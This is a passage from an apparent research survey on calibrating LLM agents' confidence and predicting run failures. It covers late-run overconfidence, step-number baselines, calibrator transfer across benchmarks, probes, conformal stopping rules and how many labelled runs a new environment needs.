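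These checkpoints depend on a run's final length, which is unknown during the run, and this leak would only make the early signals look more accurate than they are. Pooling the tasks has a similar effect, because differences in difficulty usually raise a pooled AUROC. The 0.60 therefore probably overstates how well failing runs can be detected early, and the 0.85 may overstate how well final confidence separates successful from failed attempts at the same question.

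The leak matters more for the paper's one encouraging early result. A second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and looked for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Its AUROC at the halfway point was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. But GLM-5.1 had more steps to read in longer runs, so the repeated failures may only have shown which runs would be long.

Results on other tasks are also mixed. *Doomed from the Start* reports high first-round AUROCs, but these are pooled across tasks. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, within-task prediction improved by turn 20 on SWE-agent runs but not on SWE-rebench. Using the same eight features on both collections changed the SWE-agent results by at most 0.035, so the choice of features does not explain the difference between the collections.

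Agents can be confident in their early mistakes. Lin and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld. In runs that contained a mistake, the first one came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Mean confidence in that wrong action was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama.

### Retrying after the end or intervening mid-run

*Last Step Matters* then compared two ways of acting on stated confidence, using two models on the three research benchmarks. The method from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* makes the agent reflect and replan when its confidence falls below 0.8 during a run. The other method, BrowseConf-Neg, restarts the task if the agent's confidence is below 0.9 when it answers, and tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. It allows up to ten runs in total.

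Restarting gave higher accuracy in all six combinations of model and benchmark, for a similar average number of steps, including reflections and retries. Accuracy also rose with each additional retry. This is some evidence that final confidence can separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. If confidence reflected only the question's difficulty, high-confidence attempts at a question would be no more likely to be right than low-confidence ones, so retrying until confidence was high would not improve accuracy. The warning about the previous answer may also have helped.

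For deep research, the result supports retrying after a low-confidence answer over this form of mid-run reflection. The difference may not be due to timing, because the methods also differ in what the agent is told and whether it starts over. Comparing these retries with restarts triggered at random would show how much the confidence score contributed. Restarting is easier for agents that only read web pages than for agents whose actions have side effects.

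### Overconfidence that appears late

Lin and colleagues measured calibration during a run by asking agents at each step for the probability that the whole run would succeed. On 300 HotpotQA questions with a limit of six steps, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's estimates had a calibration error (TC-ECE) of 0.125. This score pools the estimates from all steps, so it hides a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence.

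| Step | Success rate | Mean estimate | Signed gap | Gap after recalibration | Runs that reach the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.657 | 0.490 | −0.166 | −0.072 | 300 |
| 2 | 0.659 | 0.634 | −0.025 | −0.027 | 299 |
| 3 | 0.680 | 0.842 | +0.163 | +0.014 | 256 |
| 4 | 0.345 | 0.624 | +0.278 | +0.263 | 55 |
| 5 | 0.276 | 0.559 | +0.283 | +0.316 | 29 |
| 6 | 0.133 | 0.453 | +0.320 | +0.414 | 15 |

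Isotonic recalibration on all steps together lowered the TC-ECE to a nearly perfect 0.028, but estimates late in the run were still far too high. The recalibration adjusts a given confidence the same way at every step, and most of the data come from the first three steps.

Lin and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, and two smaller models on ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. The early columns below cover steps 1 to 2 on HotpotQA and steps 1 to 10 on ALFWorld. The late columns cover step 4 onward on HotpotQA and step 41 onward on ALFWorld.

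| Model and tasks | Early signed gap | Late signed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.301 | +0.832 |

The late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 estimates, but the gap grew in all four experiments, so late overconfidence is the most consistent finding.

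The gap between an agent's estimate and its success rate can grow even as the estimate falls. On HotpotQA, Qwen's mean estimate fell from 0.84 at step 3 to 0.45 at step 6, but the success rate among the remaining runs fell faster. A constant estimate of 0.5 would have been 16 points too low at step 1 and 37 points too high at step 6. The agent lowered its estimate too little as successful runs finished and left the sample.

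For Llama on ALFWorld, the estimates themselves rose. Its success rate of 32% and early gap of 0.30 imply a mean estimate of about 0.6 in the first ten steps, and its late gap implies at least 0.83 in the last ten. The same calculation for Qwen3.5-9B gives about 0.4 early and at least 0.42 late, so its confidence may hardly have changed. Barkan and colleagues kept finished runs in their averages, so the Claude Sonnet models' growing overconfidence reflects higher estimates on the same set of tasks.

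### Few runs and few successes at late steps

Late checkpoints often contain few runs because agents stop when they have an answer. Only 15 HotpotQA runs reached step 6, and two succeeded. A 95% interval for that success rate is about 2% to 40%. Small groups inflate ECE, so Lin and colleagues left steps with fewer than 30 runs out of their binned per-step scores. This excluded steps 5 and 6, where the signed gaps were largest.

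Many ALFWorld runs reached the late steps, but most of these were failing runs that continued to the limit. Although 32% of Llama's runs succeeded, only 11% of its estimates came from successful runs. The late data therefore show clearly that the estimates were too high, but provide little evidence about whether the estimates could identify the few runs that would still succeed.

### Stated confidence against the step number

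Failing runs tend to last longer, so the step number is a simple baseline to compare with stated confidence. Lin and colleagues converted the step number into a probability using a logistic regression fitted on other runs. The recalibrated rows give a fairer comparison because recalibration also uses labelled runs.

| Tasks and model | Signal | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
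| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | Stated confidence | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| | Step number | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | Stated confidence | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.549 |
| | Step number | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | Stated confidence | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| | Recalibrated | <0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
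| | Step number | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, stated confidence did worse than the step number on all three measures for both models. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's stated confidence and the step number did not differ significantly on any measure after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini's HotpotQA runs were so short that the step number had an AUROC of only 0.495. Gemini's stated confidence ranked these runs significantly better, but its TC-ECE was more than 0.2 higher. Whether stated confidence adds anything to the step number therefore depends on the model and the tasks.

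Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means its confidence tended to be higher in failing runs. This may be partly because it grew more confident at late steps, which mostly belonged to failing runs, so the AUROC might be higher if estimates were compared at the same step. Isotonic regression can't reverse a ranking, so it gave nearly every estimate the same value, the 11% share of estimates that came from successful runs. This brought the TC-ECE to almost 0, but the adjusted estimates gave no useful information about which runs would fail.

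### Longer tasks and runs that last hours

The Lin experiments compare calibration across steps within runs under a fixed limit, which doesn't show how calibration changes with task length. Comparing their short and long tasks doesn't isolate the effect of length either, because the tasks also differ in kind and in the models used. *Last Step Matters* allows a rough comparison across benchmarks, but only of discrimination. The average AUROC of final stated confidence was highest on BrowseComp, where runs were longest, at 0.89, compared with 0.85 on BrowseComp-zh and 0.79 on HLE. The questions differ too much to attribute this to run length, but it is evidence against the idea that long runs always make a final estimate worse.

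These studies have no calibration data for tasks that last hours. Their limits were 80 tool calls in *Last Step Matters*, 70 in Barkan's experiment and 50 steps in Lin's. The deep-research agents kept their history uncompressed in a context of up to 128,000 tokens. On much longer runs, an agent may have to replace earlier work with a summary. If the summary leaves out a mistake, the agent can't account for it in its final estimate.

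Measuring this would take many runs. To estimate the success rate at a late step to within about ten percentage points, an evaluator needs up to 100 runs that reach that step. If only one run in ten lasts that long, the evaluator would have to start about 1,000 runs.

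## Calibration in unfamiliar tasks, environments and models

A function fitted to convert a signal into a probability of success is accurate only for runs that resemble the ones used to fit it. Later runs may differ in the base rate of success, the kind of task, the tools and software around the model, or the model itself. The safe way to handle such a change depends on the signal.

| Signal | Only the base rate changes | New tasks, tools or software | New model |
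|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence or rerun agreement | Shift the odds | Refit the recalibration map | Refit the map |
| Fixed token score | Shift the odds | Refit the map and check that high scores still go with success | Same |
| HTC | Shift the odds | Retrain the weights | Retrain the weights |
| Probe | Shift the odds | Retrain the weights | Choose a layer again and train a new probe |

New agent software can affect calibration even if the tasks stay the same. For example, a framework that splits work into shorter steps changes HTC's length features. A probe trained on one model cannot run on another whose activations have a different size, and even if the size is the same, each number may carry different information. *Doomed from the Start* used layer 14 for Llama-3.2-3B, layer 20 for Qwen2.5-7B and layer 28 for Qwen3-1.7B.

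### When only the base rate changes

Suppose that in a setting where 60% of runs succeed, runs with a certain score succeed 75% of the time. The score raises the odds of success from 1.5:1 to 3:1, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning that successful runs get it twice as often as failed ones. If that ratio stays the same in a setting where only 20% of runs succeed, the score raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, which is a 33% chance of success.

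The table shows 150 runs in each setting, with a signal that has only a high and a low value.

| | 60% succeed | 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs with high and low scores | 60 and 30 | 20 and 10 |
| Failed runs with high and low scores | 20 and 40 | 40 and 80 |
| Success rate at the high score | 75% | 33% |
| Success rate at the low score | 43% | 11% |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ECE of the original estimates (75% and 43%) | 0 | 0.36 |

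The ranking survives because AUROC compares successful runs with failed ones, and the scores within each of those groups have the same distribution as before. To repair the calibration, multiply the odds by the ratio of the new base odds to the old ones. If $\pi$ is the old base rate and $\pi'$ the new one,

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

In the example, this divides the odds by six. It is Platt scaling with $b = 1$, so the only unknown is the new base rate. The Brier score in the second setting falls from 0.28 to 0.15, just below the 0.16 from always predicting 20%.

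An agent's base rate of success can differ widely between environments. In experiments by Mammen and colleagues, the same 14-billion-parameter model solved 71.3% of SQL tasks and 33.5% of Bash tasks. Even if a signal were equally strong evidence of success in both environments, a reading that implies a 50% chance of success on SQL would imply 17% on Bash. Further training also changes the base rate. When Hathidara trained an agent on TextWorld, its success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2%, which doubles the odds of success.

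### When the correction fails

Estimates can stay correct when the base rate falls. Consider again the two Django tasks that one agent solved 90% and 10% of the time, with an estimator that gives each run its task's success rate. If the share of runs on the easy task drops from one half to one eighth, the base rate falls from 50% to 20%, but 90% is still right for every run on the easy task. The correction would wrongly lower it to 69%. The correction applies only if the distribution of scores stays the same among successful runs and among failed runs.

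The relation between score and success may also change in the new environment. If two thirds of both successful and failed runs got the high score there, a high-scoring run would have the same 20% chance of success as any other, but the corrected estimate would still be 33%. The relation can even reverse, as it did for GPT-4o-mini's token scores between retail and telecoms tasks. The corrected estimate would then be higher for the runs that are less likely to succeed.

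The new base rate can be estimated without labels, but only under the same assumption. In the table, two thirds of successful runs and one third of failed runs get the high score. If 40% of new runs get it, the estimated base rate is 20%. If the score has become uninformative and two thirds of all new runs get it, the same calculation gives 100%.

In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) applied a predictor to models absent from its training data and found that correcting the base rate did not fully fix it. The predictor reads the run so far and stops it when the estimated probability of success, or of failure, reaches 95%. Cao used 4,989 runs by ten models on the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, repeatedly training the predictor on the runs of eight models and testing it on those of the other two, so differences between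 those two could not come from retraining.

Even after correction with each new model's true base rate, predictions of success for GPT-5-mini were typically 14 percentage points too confident, and predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were 11 points too confident. Most other differences between models were small, with medians of 2 points for predictions of success and 4 for predictions of failure. The two large errors persisted when Cao changed the training models, the tasks and the stopping threshold, but these checks all reused the same runs. A test on Terminal-Bench did not reproduce the error in failure predictions, and it could not check the error in success predictions because the success predictor never reached its threshold.

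### Moving HTC between benchmarks

HTC's designers trained calibrators on one benchmark and applied them to other benchmarks without retraining. The table compares a transferred HTC-Reduced calibrator with one trained on the target benchmark, both evaluated on GPT-4.1 runs.

| Trained on, tested on | ECE: direct, transferred | Brier: direct, transferred | AUROC: direct, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
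| SimpleQA, HotpotQA | 0.082, 0.070 | 0.183, 0.183 | 0.729, 0.732 |
| SimpleQA, StrategyQA | 0.055, 0.064 | 0.136, 0.135 | 0.665, 0.681 |
| SimpleQA, GPQA | 0.102, 0.304 | 0.213, 0.330 | 0.706, 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro, StrategyQA | 0.055, 0.028 | 0.136, 0.131 | 0.665, 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro, MATH500 | 0.048, 0.081 | 0.070, 0.083 | 0.816, 0.792 |
| MMLU-Pro, HLE | 0.031, 0.504 | 0.090, 0.349 | 0.644, 0.645 |

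The designers attribute the successful transfers to similar reasoning and similar answer formats. Similar success rates explain the ECE column at least as well. In the four transfers with low ECE, both benchmarks have success rates of roughly 70% to 90%. The other two transfers are to GPQA and HLE, where about 40% and 10% of runs succeed. Success rates aren't the whole explanation, though. A calibrator trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.278 on MATH500 but only 0.129 on HLE, even though HLE's success rate is much further from HotpotQA's than MATH500's is.

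The base-rate formula would not have restored HTC's calibration after the transfer from MMLU-Pro to HLE, even though the ranking was fully preserved, as it would be if only the base rate had changed. About 10% of HLE runs succeed, so if the estimates were too high throughout, an ECE of 0.504 implies that they averaged about 60%. Assuming that 80% of MMLU-Pro runs succeed, the formula divides the odds by 36 and turns 60% into 4%, well below the actual 10%. HTC's features had apparently already lowered the estimates part of the way, and labelled HLE runs would be needed to find out how much further to lower them.

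Some calibrators also lost their ability to rank successful runs above failed ones when transferred. The calibrator trained on GPQA had an AUROC of 0.505 on StrategyQA, which is close to chance, so no order-preserving rescaling of its scores could have made it useful there. How well a calibrator transferred also depended on the agent's model. From GPQA to GAIA, the transferred calibrator had an AUROC of 0.745 on GPT-4o's runs but only 0.537 on GPT-4.1's. Each experiment used the same model for training and testing, so these results do not show whether a calibrator fitted to one model works on another.

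### The General Agent Calibrator

The General Agent Calibrator (GAC) is a version of HTC trained on 3,446 runs pooled from seven benchmarks. Its designers tested it on the 165 GAIA tasks, none of which were in its training data.

| Calibrator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-step average token probability, uncalibrated | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| HTC-Full from knowledge questions | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.620 |
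| HTC-Full from reasoning questions | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.619 |
| HTC-Full trained on GAIA | 0.169 | 0.265 | 0.620 |
| HTC-Reduced trained on GAIA | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
| GAC-Full | 0.128 | 0.250 | 0.636 |
| GAC-Reduced | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |

GAC-Reduced had the lowest ECE, which its designers see as evidence for a universal reliability layer. But it ranked runs only moderately well, and its Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for every task. The last-step figures suggest that about 35% of the GAIA runs succeeded, so predicting 35% for every run would have scored about 0.23, slightly better than GAC-Reduced.

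A calibrator trained on fewer than 165 labelled GAIA runs had a better Brier score and AUROC than GAC, which was trained on 3,446 runs from elsewhere, but neither difference is certain with so few tasks. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.045, and even perfectly calibrated estimates would have an ECE of roughly 0.07 to 0.09 on 165 runs with ten bins. The published error ranges are much narrower because they measure variation between repeated fits, not between samples of tasks. GAC still offers a starting point for someone with no labels, since it had a better Brier score, AUROC and ECE than the calibrators trained on a single domain.

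### Probes and stated confidence

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues give the clearest example of a probe failing to transfer. Their probes predict whether an agent's last action worked. A probe trained on artificial states written from templates had an AUROC of only 0.63 on real phone-screen descriptions, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for probes trained on phone data. Shifting the probe's predicted odds cannot recover that loss, because it leaves the ranking of states unchanged. However, a probe trained on only ten labelled phone episodes ranked states better than the model's own score did.

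Most other evidence on probes in several environments comes from probes that were retrained for each one. Mammen and colleagues fitted a new probe for each of their nine combinations of model and environment. The ALFWorld test in *Doomed from the Start* also used newly trained probes and thresholds. These results show that the method works in more than one environment, but they don't show that a probe still works in a new environment without retraining.

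Changing a model's settings can weaken a probe's signal even if the probe is retrained. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each reasoning level of GPT-OSS-20B, but AUROC on maths still fell at high effort. On programming problems it hardly changed (0.71 at low, 0.67 at medium and 0.69 at high effort), so the loss depends on the task. These results are for single answers, and the effect on agent runs is unknown.

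Models trained to estimate their own success can keep some of the benefit on new tasks but lose calibration. This happened to Damani and colleagues' question-answering model outside HotpotQA and to Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) on arithmetic. Neither test involved an agent acting in an environment. Hathidara's TextWorld experiment did, but it retrained the agent's confidence on TextWorld. Retraining raised within-task AUROC at the first step by 0.265 (0.107 to 0.428) on the tasks that allowed a paired comparison, but this does not show how well the ALFWorld-trained agent would have done on TextWorld without it.

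### What conformal prediction promises

Conformal prediction uses labelled calibration runs to set a threshold with a fixed error rate. Suppose a user wants to stop failing runs early but accepts stopping at most 10% of the runs that would have succeeded. The user takes 99 successful runs, sorts their failure scores from low to high and sets the threshold at the 90th score. A new successful run is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in this order. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of stopping the run is at most 10%.

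This argument works for any signal, though with a poor one the rule stops few failing runs. But it requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the probabilities. If successful runs in a new environment are longer and contain more error messages, the rule might stop 40% of them instead of 10%, because more of them score above the old threshold. The user might never notice, because a stopped run has no final outcome.

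A change in the base rate alone does less damage to this guarantee, because the threshold depends only on successful runs. It does more damage to a guarantee about the runs a user accepts. In the example with 150 runs, accepting every high-scoring run keeps two thirds of the successful runs in both settings, but the failure rate among accepted runs rises from 25% to 67%.

*Doomed from the Start* uses a stricter binomial bound because the simple conformal threshold can miss its target when the calibration set is small. Both methods require new runs to resemble the old ones. After a shift, according to the paper, a user must refresh the probe, the thresholds and the final check with new labelled data. The binomial bound also assumes that runs are independent, which several attempts at the same task are not.

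Lin and colleagues also note that older uncertainty methods often assume that data points are independent and come from the same distribution. Treating a whole run as one data point avoids the dependence between an agent's steps, but runs from different environments can still follow different distributions.

### How many labelled runs a new environment needs

To estimate a success rate $p$ to within $d$ at 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

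$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

labelled runs. For a base rate near 20% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 62. Other checks take more. The table assumes that 20% of runs succeed and that each run is on a different task.

| What to check | Labelled runs |
|---|---|
| Base rate, to within 10 points | 62 |
| Success rate at a score that 40% of runs get, to within 10 points | Up to 240 |
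| AUROC of about 0.70, to within 0.10 | About 200 |
| That a stop rule keeps at least 95% of successful runs | At least 295 |
| That a stop rule keeps at least 98% of successful runs | At least 745 |

The last two rows follow from requiring that the rule stop none of 59 and 149 successful runs, respectively. Large errors can be detected with far fewer runs. In the base-rate example, about 16 of 40 labelled runs would have the high score, and if only a third of those succeeded, the evaluator could already rule out a 75% success rate.

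About 100 labelled runs are enough for a usable first check. They give the base rate to within about 8 points and reveal gross miscalibration, but they leave an AUROC of 0.70 uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction. Repeated attempts at the same tasks add less information than runs on different tasks. *Continue or Restart?* measured correlations of 0.71 or higher between the outcomes of coding agents' repeated attempts at a task. At a correlation of 0.71, 200 runs with four attempts per task give about as precise a base rate as 64 runs on different tasks.
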